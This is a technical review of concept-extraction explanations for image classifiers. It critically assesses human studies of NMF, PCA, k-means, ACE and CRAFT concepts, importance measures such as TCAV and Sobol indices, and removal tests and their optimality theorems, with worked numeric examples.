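NMF beat PCA significantly on all three classifiers, by 23 to 37 percentage points (p < 0.001). It beat k-means significantly only on Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). On the two ResNet-50 networks, its lead over k-means was 8.1 points for ImageNet (p = 0.159) and 2.5 points for birds (p = 1.00). With about 17 people per group, a real difference of either size could easily fail to reach significance, so these results don't show that NMF and k-means are equally easy to understand. Zhang and colleagues conclude that k-means is more interpretable than PCA, but on Inception-V3 the two were only 4.8 points apart (p = 0.754).

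PCA's scores on ImageNet, 38% and 40%, are closer to guessing than they look, because Zhang and colleagues excluded everyone who scored below 20%. If people guessed at random on 15 questions, about 40% of them would be excluded, and the rest would average about 27%. PCA's scores are only 11 to 13 points above that average.

#### Names

Zhang and colleagues compared the descriptions by turning them into vectors with GloVe, which gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. They averaged the cosine similarity between participants' descriptions. PCA's concepts had the least consistent descriptions on every classifier, but the differences were significant only for birds.

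The measure may not be sensitive enough to separate the methods on ImageNet. If one person calls a concept "ear" and another calls it "nose", they disagree about what it is, but the two words often occur in similar contexts, so their vectors should still be fairly similar. Since all the concepts in a question came from one class, many wrong descriptions would also have been related to the right one.

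#### Confidence

People rarely noticed that they understood PCA's concepts less well. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the PCA and NMF groups were both 78% confident, but the PCA group was 38% accurate and the NMF group was 74% accurate. On Inception-V3, the most accurate group was the least confident, although the differences in confidence were not significant. The groups did not differ significantly on either ImageNet classifier in how understandable, satisfying, sufficient and complete they rated the explanations.

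In the bird experiment, some ratings did differ between methods. Confidence was 61% with PCA and 80% with NMF (p = 0.002), and people were less satisfied with PCA than with k-means (p = 0.023). Ratings in the other experiments may have been similar partly because each participant saw only one method and had no better concepts to compare it with. People using an explanation in practice usually have nothing to compare it with either, so a satisfaction survey is a poor substitute for testing whether they understand it.

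*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in vision transformers, a newer type of image model. Of the six models tested, people were most confident when describing features from DINOv2. Yet their descriptions of those features were the least consistent, and they were worst at pointing to where the features would be active in a new image.

### How far the comparison extends

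Zhang and colleagues chose the classes and the correct answers at random. This is a strength, because papers on concept extraction usually illustrate their methods with a handful of concepts, and a few good examples are weak evidence about the rest. The test still favoured clear cases, because every concept had a high weight for its class and every test image strongly activated its concept.

Each group judged only 15 concepts in the test, and everyone in a group must have judged the same ones, since Zhang and colleagues compared their descriptions. The p values therefore indicate whether other people would respond similarly to these concepts, but are less informative about other concepts. *FaCT* (2025) instead describes a survey that spread 460 questions about concepts from the convolutional network DenseNet-121 over ten groups. It received 38 complete responses, or about four per question.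 That is too few to judge any single concept, but it can be enough for an average over many. In a pilot for *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, testing more features stabilised a model's score more than testing each feature on more people.

The display may also have put PCA at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues illustrated each concept with its highest-scoring images, so for a contrast like "eye minus mouth", people would have seen the eyes but not the mouths. Showing the lowest-scoring images too might have helped, although an explanation made of contrasts would still be harder to understand.

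#### K-means as a stand-in for ACE

The k-means results are often relevant to ACE, but they don't test it. Zhang and colleagues assumed that clustering positions of the feature map gives concepts similar to those ACE finds by clustering segments. ACE's filtering should make its concepts look more uniform, so people might have matched them more accurately than they matched the k-means concepts on ResNet-50 (66.3%).

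*Sparks of Explainability* presents NMF as a promising middle ground between PCA and k-means and cites human studies in support. Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports NMF well against PCA, but its support against k-means comes mainly from one of the three classifiers tested. The CRAFT experiments can't isolate the effect of the factorisation method, because they compare CRAFT with ACE, which also cuts up the images differently. Sparsity and stability aren't reliable proxies for human understanding either, since k-means was sparser and more stable than NMF in Fel and colleagues' measurements, yet people didn't match its concepts any better.

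#### Too few concepts to preserve the predictions?

The participants saw five concepts out of ten, whereas NMF and PCA needed 30 or more per class to keep accuracy loss to 2–5%. NMF's ten concepts are not a subset of its thirty, so the concepts that people could recognise are different from those that preserved most of the accuracy. With thirty concepts, some would probably be finer variants of others, which would make matching harder. The experiment does not show that any one set of NMF concepts is both recognisable to people and close to the original network's predictions.

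### Intruders and words

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's concepts in two experiments with about 30 people each. In the first, participants saw six images and had to pick the one that was conceptually different. Fifteen questions used concepts from ACE, and fifteen used concepts that people had labelled by hand in the Broden collection. Participants chose correctly 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with the hand-labelled ones, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

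These scores show that the concepts were coherent, but the test was too easy to show which were clearer. The difference between 99% and 97% is 0.3 questions out of 15. A harder test would be needed to tell whether ACE's concepts are as clear as those chosen by people.

In the second experiment, participants chose the more meaningful of two sets of images. One set held four segments of an ACE concept and the other held four random segments from the same class. Participants picked the concept 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and then described their choice with one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers.

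Ghorbani and colleagues infer that the concepts have consistent verbal meanings, but people agreed only moderately on what to call them. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Everyone had seen the same thing in the pictures, but the two kinds of label imply different predictions about the network. If it detects faces, a person seen from behind should not activate the concept. Even full agreement on a word would not show what the network detects, since 30 people could all choose "wheel" for a concept that responds to anything round.

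The 15 questions in each experiment also cover a tiny part of ACE's output. The method could have returned as many as 2,500 concepts (up to 25 clusters for each of 100 classes), and Ghorbani and colleagues don't report how they chose the ones they tested.

#### Intruders from the same class

A harder version of the intruder test gave much lower scores. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class, so guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time. The 36 machine-learning experts found 70% of the intruders and the 37 laypeople found 61%. The lower scores don't mean that CRAFT's concepts are less coherent than ACE's, because an intruder is harder to find when it resembles the other crops. For example, a dog's ear is much harder to spot among dogs' cheeks than among wheels.

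Fel and colleagues used the test mainly to check whether splitting a concept at an earlier layer makes it clearer. With the sub-concepts, accuracy rose to 75% for experts (p = 0.18) and 67% for laypeople (p = 0.043). They also showed participants a crop and asked whether it better fitted the original concept or one of its sub-concepts. Experts chose the sub-concept 76% of the time and laypeople 75%.

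That preference is weaker evidence than the intruder test. Recursion builds a sub-concept from a narrower set of crops, so its examples should resemble one another more. People could prefer the sub-concept for that reason, even if the split meant nothing to them. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and Fel and colleagues recruited the experts through an announcement at their own laboratory and company.

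### NMF directions compared with single channels

The case for concept extraction began with the claim that directions are easier to interpret than single channels. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this claim with people. They took 80 channels from many layers of ResNet-50 and paired each with an NMF direction from the same layer:

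1. Find the 300 images that most activate the channel.
2. Apply CRAFT to the layer's activations for these images, with $k = 10$.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest across the 300 images.

In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel or a direction, and nine contrasting images, then decided which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones. Random guessing would be right half the time. The researchers recruited 481 people for three experiments and analysed the 392 who passed their checks. Each participant judged either 40 channels or 40 directions.

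In the first experiment, accuracy was 83.5% for the NMF directions and 78.8% for the channels. However, participants could sometimes answer by elimination. If all the contrasting images showed monkeys, a participant could reject the new image of a monkey without knowing what the other nine images had in common. In the second experiment, Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrasting images from the same categories as the activating ones, or from related categories. The gap widened, with accuracy of 85.1% for the NMF directions and 76.2% for the channels. In a third experiment, which used the same control on an older convolutional network, VGG-16, the gap was smaller, at 81.5% and 77.1%.

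A later control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* shows how much elimination can inflate the scores. It used the original design, without matched categories, but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the channel. Participants should have been right half the time, but on ResNet-50 they were right 60% of the time. The 78.8% for channels in the first experiment is therefore about 19 points above a realistic baseline, rather than 29 points above chance. Nobody measured this baseline for NMF directions, so the second experiment is better evidence than the first, although Colin and colleagues say that matching categories only partly solved the problem.

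The advantage of NMF grew in deeper layers. Accuracy for the directions rose with depth in both networks (r = 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG-16), while accuracy for channels showed no significant trend after correction for multiple tests. This supports the common practice of extracting concepts from late layers. The directions were about as important to the classifier's output as the channels on ResNet-50, and slightly more important on VGG-16, so the gain in clarity didn't come from picking patterns that the network doesn't use.

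The researchers tested one direction out of every ten, and chose it because it was common among the channel's top images. The other nine may be less clear, which matters because an explanation of a class normally uses several concepts. The experiments show that some NMF directions are easier to recognise than single channels, but they included no directions from PCA or k-means, so they do not show that NMF is the best way to find such directions.

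### The evaluation of Activation-Based Concepts

Bianchi and colleagues compared their method, ABC, with CRAFT in a matching game. Players answered 40 questions, 20 for each method, in random order. Each question showed an example image and three groups of five images, and the player had to find the group that represented the same concept as the example. Choosing only the right group earned one point, and choosing two groups that included the right one earned half a point. Random guessing averages a third of a point per question, whether the player chooses one group or two.

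The researchers excluded one of the 217 players for scoring worse than chance. The others averaged 94.9% on ABC's concepts and 69.3% on CRAFT's (p ≤ 0.001). Most were university students. The 142 who described themselves as experts in machine learning did no better than the rest. The researchers used a statistical test that assumes the two sets of scores came from different people, although every player answered both kinds of question. Because the gap is 26 points, a paired test would almost certainly give the same result.

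The gap between ABC and CRAFT is hard to interpret because ABC's clean-up of incoherent and near-duplicate concepts makes a matching game easier. The right group looks more uniform, and the wrong groups look less like it. CRAFT kept its default of ten concepts per class, including any that overlapped. Applying the same clean-up to CRAFT's concepts would show how much of the gap comes from better crops, but Bianchi and colleagues don't report this comparison.

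A method can also score better in a matching game by returning fewer concepts. Two very different concepts per class would be almost impossible to confuse, but they would leave out most of what the network uses. A test of recognition therefore needs to be paired with a test of how much the concepts cover.

#### The removal test

In addition to the game, Bianchi and colleagues ran a removal test on 5,000 images, 500 from each of ten classes. For each concept, they zeroed the 5% of the image where the concept's heatmap had the highest values and measured how far the class logit fell. They ran one version that removed the concepts one after another, starting with the most important, and another that removed each concept separately.

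The logit fell with both methods, and concepts ranked as more important caused larger drops. ABC's top concept caused a larger drop than CRAFT's, and the curves were otherwise similar. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that ABC is easier to understand than CRAFT and has comparable fidelity.

The test checks only whether the regions of the retained concepts matter. It can't detect what ABC lost by deleting incoherent concepts, because it leaves them out. It also compares ABC only with CRAFT. Setting 5% of an image to zero can lower the logit wherever the patch falls on the object, so a comparison with random patches of the same size would help show how much the choice of concept matters. The test also doesn't measure output fidelity, because ABC's final concepts don't rebuild the activations.

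### Predicting the classifier

People can recognise and name a concept that has nothing to do with the classifier's decision. If a factorisation returned a clear "sky" concept with a weight of zero, participants would easily match images to it and agree on its name, but would learn nothing about how the network recognises aeroplanes. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to the experiments with ACE and ICE, and calls assigning images to concepts an oversimplified task that can't measure what people have learned about the model.

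Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, propose a more demanding test. Participants study images together with the classifier's predictions and some form of explanation, and then predict the classifier's output on new images without any explanation. The utility of the explanations is

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without them})}.$$

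A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. People don't see the explanations during the test, so they have to learn a rule that applies to new images. An explanation that only reveals the prediction for the image it accompanies doesn't help them.

In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues used this test in three scenarios, each with a different classifier. The first distinguishes huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorts leaves into groups that untrained people find hard to tell apart. The third distinguishes red foxes from kit foxes, but misclassifies half of the images used. Participants completed three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images. The table gives their accuracy averaged over the rounds, with the utility in brackets.

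| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best of six heatmap methods | 82.5% (1.34) | 85.0% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| ACE | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

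People who saw CRAFT's concepts and their locations predicted the husky-versus-wolf classifier's output almost perfectly, and the locations alone added about 10 points. The classifier's rule was also simple enough to state in a sentence, so participants had little left to learn once they saw that the concepts were snow and grass.

For leaves, people scored 11 points higher with CRAFT than with no explanation, but only 1.1 points higher than with the best heatmap method. With 32 people answering 21 questions each, CRAFT's average has a standard error of at least 1.3 points, so the experiment can't show that concepts helped more than heatmaps for leaves.

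In the fox scenario, people predicted the classifier's output less accurately with every concept-based explanation than with no explanation. Fel and colleagues say only that no method exceeded the baseline. The concepts may have hurt predictions by teaching people to recognise the animals. Because the classifier was wrong on half of the images, someone who always named the right species would score 50%, close to the 47–53% that people scored with these explanations.

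CRAFT's example of the astronaut classified as a shovel shows that concepts can make one error understandable after it has happened, but the fox experiment suggests that they don't necessarily help people predict errors. The experiment is a better guide to typical performance because it involved many images and people who had no part in choosing them.

Even the positive results call for some caution. The scores for heatmaps and for no explanation are identical to those Colin and colleagues had published earlier, so Fel and colleagues compared new participants with an older group instead of randomly assigning people to all conditions. The new groups were also small, with 22 to 32 people each. For huskies and wolves, the reported group sizes add up to 76, but the stated total is 84.

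The test compares complete explanations, and CRAFT and ACE also differ in their image regions and in how they estimate importance, so the gap between them can't be attributed to NMF. A version of the test that changed only the factorisation would show whether people also learn more about the classifier from concepts that are easier to recognise, which Zhang and colleagues' matching task leaves open.

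There is some reason to doubt that technical measurements can show whether people understand the concepts. When Colin and colleagues tested heatmap methods on 1,150 people, none of the standard faithfulness metrics predicted which methods would be useful. Those metrics are based on removing pixels and don't measure output fidelity, so the finding may not apply to concepts. Still, a more accurate reconstruction may not make an explanation more helpful.

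#### Finding out what a classifier relies on

Sixt and colleagues gave people another practical task, identifying the features that influence a classifier. They generated images of two imaginary animals made of blocks, which differ mainly in the position of their legs. They also made the colour and shape of the blocks partly predictive of the species. They measured how much the classifier relied on each feature by changing one at a time. Changing the legs altered 42% of the predictions, changing the colour 7%, and changing the shape 4%. Changing the background, which carried no information about the species, altered 3%, with no consistent direction.

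In the main study, 240 participants judged whether each feature was relevant to the classifier. Some saw concepts in a format similar to ICE's, and others saw only a grid of images sorted by the classifier's score. Participants who saw the grid, which involves no explanation method, gave better answers than those who saw the concepts.

This seriously challenges the usefulness of concepts, but it is only a weak test of NMF. The network had negative activations, so Sixt and colleagues used a matrix factorisation without the non-negativity constraint. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that concepts found this way are much harder to recognise. The five concepts that Sixt and colleagues displayed were also only weakly correlated with the classifier's output (0.21 to 0.34). The most important feature was the position of the legs relative to the body, and highlighting a region shows where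 the legs are but does not make clear that their position matters.

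## Concept importance and removal tests

A concept can also help to reconstruct the activations without affecting the prediction. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass behind a St Bernard. Grass may account for much of the photograph's activations, so a factorisation that minimises reconstruction error is likely to include it, but the network might recognise the dog just as well without the grass. At the last layer of ResNet-50, this happens when the grass concept's direction is perpendicular to the weights for the St Bernard class.

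Analysts have to calculate each concept's importance from the network itself, because common sense isn't a safe guide to which concepts matter. When Ghorbani and colleagues ranked ACE's concepts for basketball pictures, the players' jerseys came out as more important than the ball. They then looked at 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

### Measures of importance

#### The TCAV score

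Kim and colleagues proposed the TCAV score (short for testing with CAVs) to measure how much a concept matters to a class:

1. Scale the CAV $v$ to length one.
2. For each image of the class, compute how fast the class logit changes when its activations $a$ move a tiny step along $v$. This is the directional derivative.
3. Report the share of images for which the derivative is positive.

With $n$ images, the two formulas are

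$$S_c(a) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g_c(a + \epsilon v) - g_c(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_c(a)\cdot v, \qquad \mathrm{TCAV}_c = \frac{\#\{i : S_c(a_i) > 0\}}{n}.$$

A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that slightly more "stripes" would raise the zebra logit in 90% of the zebra images. The score ignores the size of the increase, so a concept that barely raises the logit in every image scores 1, while one that raises it a great deal in 80% of the images scores 0.8. Kim and colleagues repeat the training and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5.

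ACE ranks its concepts by this score. In ICE, Zhang and colleagues keep the size of the derivative and average it over images and positions.

#### Gradient times input

The derivative doesn't take into account how much of the concept an image contains. A network may be very sensitive to grass, but grass can't explain its prediction for a picture that has none. Gradient times input corrects this by multiplying the derivative by the concept score:

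$$\varphi_j(u) = u_j\,\frac{\partial\, g_c(uV^{\top})}{\partial u_j}.$$

Two related measures consider a larger change in the concept scores instead of the derivative at a single point. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight path from all-zero concept scores to the image's actual scores, then multiplies each concept's average by its score. Occlusion sets one concept score to zero and measures how much the logit falls.

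#### Sobol indices

In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues object that large vision models have noisy gradients, and that the noise gets worse the farther the layer is from the output. They use total Sobol indices instead, a tool from sensitivity analysis that requires no gradients:

1. Draw a random mask $M$ with one number between 0 and 1 for each concept.
2. Multiply each concept score by its number, rebuild the activations and run the head, which gives $Y = g_c((u \circ M)V^{\top})$.
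3. Repeat this for many masks and compute the variance of $Y$.
4. For concept $i$, compute how much $Y$ varies when only $M_i$ changes, average this over the settings of the other concepts, and divide by the total variance.

Writing $M_{\sim i}$ for all the mask entries except $M_i$, the index is

$$S_i^{T} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

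The index includes interactions, so it can detect a concept that matters only when another is present. However, a variance is never negative, so the index can't distinguish a concept that supports the class from one that counts against it.

#### From one image to a class

Measuring concept importance on single images can reveal differences that a class average hides. In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues summarise a concept by its prevalence (how often it is the most important concept in an image) and its reliability (the network's accuracy on those images). For lemons, peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images. A concept for piles of round yellow objects was much less reliable, with 40% accuracy on the images where it was most important.

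### The last layer

The split of the class score behind the inversion test also gives an exact formula for concept importance at the last layer. With $r_p$ again for the residual, substituting $a_p = \sum_j u_{pj} v_j + r_p$ into the pooled linear head gives

$$g_c(A) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bar{u}_j\,\beta_j + \bar{r}\cdot w_c + b_c, \qquad \beta_j = v_j \cdot w_c .$$

Each concept contributes $\bar{u}_j\beta_j$ to a single prediction, where $\bar{u}_j$ is its average score and $\beta_j$ is a weight that is the same for every image. Zhang and colleagues use $\beta_j$ as the concept's importance for the class.

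The residual can be large. For example, suppose NMF rebuilds the image $(3,0,1)$ as $(2,0,2)$ from two units of eye, and the head has weights $(2,1,0)$ and no bias. The true score is 6. The eye contributes $2 \times 2 = 4$ and the mouth contributes nothing. The residual $(1,0,-1)$ contributes the other 2, so a list of concept contributions would leave out a third of the score.

The formula also shows how the importance measures differ. At this layer the derivative is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1 and can't rank the concepts that support a class. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all equal $\bar{u}_j\beta_j$. The Sobol index reduces to the square of this contribution divided by the sum of all the concepts' squared contributions. The table lists the measures for the image $(2,2,4)$, which contains two units of eye and two of mouth.

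| Measure | At the last layer | Head (2, 1, 0): eye, mouth | Head (1, −1, 0): eye, mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV score | 1 if $\beta_j > 0$, otherwise 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Weight | $\beta_j$ | 2, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Gradient times input | $\bar{u}_j\beta_j$ | 4, 2 | 2, −2 |
| Total Sobol index | $(\bar{u}_j\beta_j)^2 / \sum_i (\bar{u}_i\beta_i)^2$ | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The TCAV score does not show that the eye contributes twice as much as the mouth in the first head, and the Sobol index does not show that the two concepts affect the output in opposite directions in the second.

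Unlike contributions, weights depend on the scale of the CAVs. Doubling $v_j$ and halving its scores leaves the factorisation unchanged but doubles $\beta_j$. Weights are therefore comparable between concepts only if all the CAVs have the same length.

#### Importance for one class or between two

A concept can raise a class logit without helping the network choose that class. Adding the same vector $t$ to the weights of all 1,000 classes would change every logit by the same amount and leave predictions unchanged, but it would shift the weight of every concept by $v_j \cdot t$. Importance for a single logit therefore mixes evidence for the class with evidence that many classes share.

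Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, avoid this by explaining the difference between two logits. At the last layer, the contribution of concept $j$ to the lead of class $c$ over class $c'$ is $\bar{u}_j\, v_j \cdot (w_c - w_{c'})$, and the shared vector $t$ cancels. They applied the method to a ResNet-50 with ten NMF concepts fitted on each class. In the choice between a beagle and an English foxhound, one of the beagle concepts favoured the foxhound. Another was important for the beagle logit but made much less difference to the choice, because it also raised the foxhound logit.

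Shared evidence can also help explain mistakes. In *FaCT*, a network classified a basketball picture as volleyball, and concepts for balls and jerseys contributed to the logits for both classes.

### Removal tests

To check an importance ranking, researchers remove concepts and measure the effect on the output. In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues adapted three such tests from work on pixel heatmaps:

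- **Deletion** starts with all the concepts and sets their scores to zero one at a time, with the most important first. After each step, the head computes the logit from the rebuilt activations. A good ranking makes the logit fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better.
- **Insertion** starts with every score at zero and restores the concepts one at a time. A larger area is better.
- **The correlation test**, which they call C-μFidelity, removes random groups of concepts and correlates the change in the logit with the total importance of the group.

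Fel and colleagues write that insertion adds concepts in increasing order of importance. This must be a slip, since a good ranking would then get a poor score.

With a linear head, the insertion test gives no information beyond the deletion test. Removing a concept lowers the logit by exactly as much as restoring it raises the logit, so if both tests take the concepts in the same order, one curve is the other flipped vertically. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) notes a similar redundancy in its version of the tests, where insertion follows the deletion path in reverse.

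#### Results by method and layer

In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues compared Sobol indices with TCAV on 100,000 ImageNet images, using five random seeds. The Sobol ranking gave steeper deletion and insertion curves for concepts from NMF, PCA and two other factorisations. If they ran the test at the last layer, TCAV was a weak baseline, because many concepts would have had tied scores. The unrounded derivative, or gradient times input, would have been a stronger baseline.

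The broader 2023 comparison covered eight importance measures across ResNet-50's four stages. Results on all three tests improved towards the end of the network. Fel and colleagues used integrated gradients instead of Sobol indices for the rest of that work.

However, part of the improvement is guaranteed, because when the head is linear, several of the importance measures equal the drop in the logit measured in the tests. The result shows that estimating importance is harder at earlier layers, but not that the concepts found at the last layer are better.

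*FaCT* describes a way to get exact contributions at earlier layers too, using B-cos networks. Each layer of these networks applies a linear transformation that depends on the input, so every logit is a sum of concept contributions. Removing concepts in order of these contributions lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than removing them in order of Sobol indices or plain gradients, and the gap was largest at early layers.

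In one early layer, deleting just a few concepts unexpectedly caused a sharp fall in accuracy, because those concepts contributed to every decision. When the researchers protected them from deletion, the built-in contributions still gave the best ranking. A steep curve can therefore come from removing something that every prediction depends on, which reveals little about why the network predicted a particular class.

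#### Removing pixels or weights

ACE has no reconstruction to modify, so Ghorbani and colleagues removed concepts from the image. They divided 1,000 validation images into segments and assigned each segment to the most similar concept. They then looked for the smallest set of concepts sufficient for the right prediction, and the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong. The five most important concepts alone restored about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had originally classified correctly.

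The comparisons were adding and removing concepts in random order or from least to most important. They don't control for how much of the image each concept covers. If important concepts tend to cover more, removing them would hurt the network's predictions more, regardless of what they show.

In another experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. The network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. This suggests that the network can recognize some classes from their textures and parts even without the usual arrangement.

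*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) tests removal by masking pixels and by zeroing the weights of the channels in which a concept is strong. Removing the first five concept directions reduced test accuracy from 76.2% to 67.6%. Zeroing weights leaves the image intact, but it can damage other concepts that use the same channels. In the example of eyes and mouths, removing the eye $(1,0,1)$ this way would disable the first and third channels, changing a mouth from $(0,1,1)$ to $(0,1,0)$.

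The result of a removal test also depends on which output it measures. *FACE* measures accuracy instead of the logit, so its deletion curve moves only when a prediction switches between right and wrong. Kumar and Ahuja found that each new extraction method they reviewed came with its own way of measuring faithfulness, which makes the published results hard to compare.

### The optimality theorems

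Fel and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and a random-masking method called RISE are all optimal for deletion and insertion at the last layer. More generally, any measure that ranks the concepts by their contributions $\bar{u}_j\beta_j$ is optimal, because removing concept $j$ lowers the logit by $\bar{u}_j\beta_j$ regardless of which other concepts are already gone. Removing the largest contribution first therefore gives the lowest possible logit after every step, and so the smallest area under the curve.

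A second theorem states that the same four measures are optimal for the correlation test. With a linear head, the contributions of a group of concepts sum to exactly the change caused by removing the group, so the correlation is 1. RISE gives the contributions only up to an additive constant and a scale factor, but neither affects the correlation when all groups are the same size.

Sobol indices are not on the list because they ignore signs. Suppose three concepts contribute 3, 1 and −4 to a logit with no bias, so the logit starts at 0. Deleting them from largest to smallest contribution gives logits of −3, −4 and 0. The Sobol order starts with the −4 and gives 4, 1 and 0, so the first deletion raises the logit. This order is still useful to an analyst looking for influential concepts of either sign, because the −4 affects the logit most. If all contributions are positive, Sobol indices give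 the same order as the four optimal measures.

The theorems compare rankings of a given set of concepts and provide no evidence that the concepts are good. The proof works for any $V$, so filling $V$ with random directions and ranking them by contribution would give an optimal ranking of meaningless concepts. The tests also start from the rebuilt activations, so they don't measure what the factorisation lost. For the image $(3,0,1)$, deletion would start at a score of 4, although the network's own score is 6.

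The theorems also don't cover earlier layers, where removing one concept can change the effect of removing another. At the last layer, they apply only to the logit of one class, so the concept that contributes most to the beagle logit isn't necessarily the one whose removal would change the network's prediction from beagle to foxhound.

### Does zero mean absence?

One of Kumar and Ahuja's two objections to removal tests is that setting a concept to zero may not remove it, or may affect other concepts too.

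Removing a PCA direction can also add something to an image. The eye-only image $(2,0,2)$ is the sum of PCA's two directions, "eye plus mouth" $(1,1,2)$ and "eye minus mouth" $(1,-1,0)$. Removing "eye minus mouth" leaves $(1,1,2)$, which contains a mouth that was not in the image. If the head had a mouth class with weights $(0,1,0)$, the score for that class would rise from 0 to 1. The test would attribute this change to the removal of a concept, although the removal also added a mouth. With centred PCA, setting all the scores to zero leaves the average image, $(1.25, 1.25, 2.5)$, which contains both an eye and a mouth.

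For NMF, zero is a more natural choice. Removing the eye from $(1,1,2)$ leaves exactly one mouth. But this relies on NMF having found the right concepts, and it can return a "mouth" that is partly an eye when the two always occur together. Also, when one thing is absent from a photograph, something else is usually in its place. A dog that isn't standing on grass is on a floor, sand or snow, but setting the grass score to zero doesn't add any of these.

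Using a different baseline can reverse the ranking. For the weak face $(1,1,2)$ and the head $(2,1,0)$, with a baseline of zero, the eye contributes 2 and the mouth 1, so the eye ranks first. If removing a concept instead means setting it to its average over the four images, which is 1.25 for both, the eye contributes $(1 - 1.25)\times 2 = -0.5$ and the mouth −0.25, so the mouth ranks first. Each ranking is optimal for its own version of the test, and the theorems can't be used to decide which version is right.

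Tests on pixels have the same problem. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the choice of baseline strongly affects how heatmap methods rank on insertion and deletion, and that baselines that remove more information tend to produce less realistic inputs. Kumar and Ahuja mention averaging over plausible values of the missing feature as a more accurate alternative, but this takes a lot of computation.

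### Activations that the network never produces

Their second objection is that the altered activations may lie outside the range the network produces on real images. A highly nonlinear network can behave unpredictably there, so the logit might fall because the input is unusual rather than because the missing concept is important.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises two findings about tests that delete pixels. The ROAR study showed that the drop in performance after deletion reflects both the importance of the deleted pixels and the effect of unfamiliar inputs, and it retrained the network on the altered images to separate the two. The ROAD study showed that the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the class. For instance, a grey wheel-shaped patch still suggests a vehicle. After retraining, however, the results describe a new network that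 may have learned to rely on other features.

The objection is weaker at the last layer. A linear head applies the same formula to realistic and unrealistic activations, so its logits don't become erratic. The other objection, that zero may not mean absence, still applies there. Both objections apply in full at earlier layers.

Rebuilding activations from a reduced set of concepts also introduces reconstruction error. Visser and colleagues avoid this by working on the original activations and subtracting the part that lies along the concept's direction:

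$$a' = a - \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v .$$

This keeps the residual, but it can change an image that doesn't contain the concept. Subtracting the eye direction $(1,0,1)$ from the mouth-only image $(0,2,2)$ gives $(-1,2,1)$. The image changes because eyes and mouths share the third channel, and the result contains a negative number, which a ReLU layer can't produce. Setting the eye's NMF score to zero would have left the image unchanged, since that score was already zero.

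### The case for intervening

Defenders of removal tests reply that these tests at least involve changing something and observing the result. Visser and colleagues argue that if a concept is important for a decision, perturbing it should produce a measurable change. For instance, completeness can't establish whether a network uses the sky to recognise aeroplanes, but removing the sky from the activations can show that the logit for "aeroplane" doesn't depend on the sky.

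Visser and colleagues tested their contrastive ranking on 202 pairs of classes by removing the top two concepts with the projection method. This moved one class's lead over the other in the predicted direction by more than removing random concepts did. The contrastive ranking's advantage over an ordinary single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival class. For the beagle and the foxhound, they tried both removal methods, and both supported the order and direction of the effects. They caution against relying on the exact size of the scores because the reconstruction loses information.

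Unrealistic activations do not always invalidate a test either. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that several established techniques deliberately create them to test which parts of a network are responsible for a behaviour. ACE's collages looked nothing like photographs, but the network often assigned them to the expected class.

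The reply is sound, but it helps least at the last layer, where removal tests are most reliable. The effect of removing a concept there follows directly from its score and weight, so the experiment only confirms a multiplication. At earlier layers, removal can reveal something that the weights don't, but a large drop could come from an unrealistic input rather than the concept's importance. Comparing it with the drop from equally large changes in random directions would help separate the two explanations. Kumar and Ahuja consider removal tests too unreliable to use, and instead check how well a linear formula predicts the logits from the concept scores and importance numbers.

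## Checking explanations with a linear predictor

To connect an explanation to a prediction, a person has to get from the concepts, scores and importance numbers on display to the class scores. Kumar and Ahuja treat the surrogate as a stand-in for this mental calculation. If it is too complicated for anyone to carry out, a high fidelity score is weak evidence that the explanation tells people how the network reached its output. They call this a hidden cost in interpretability and set three requirements:

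- The surrogate should be as simple as possible.
- It should use every part of the explanation, including the importance numbers.
- The error should cover all classes, not only the predicted or the correct one.

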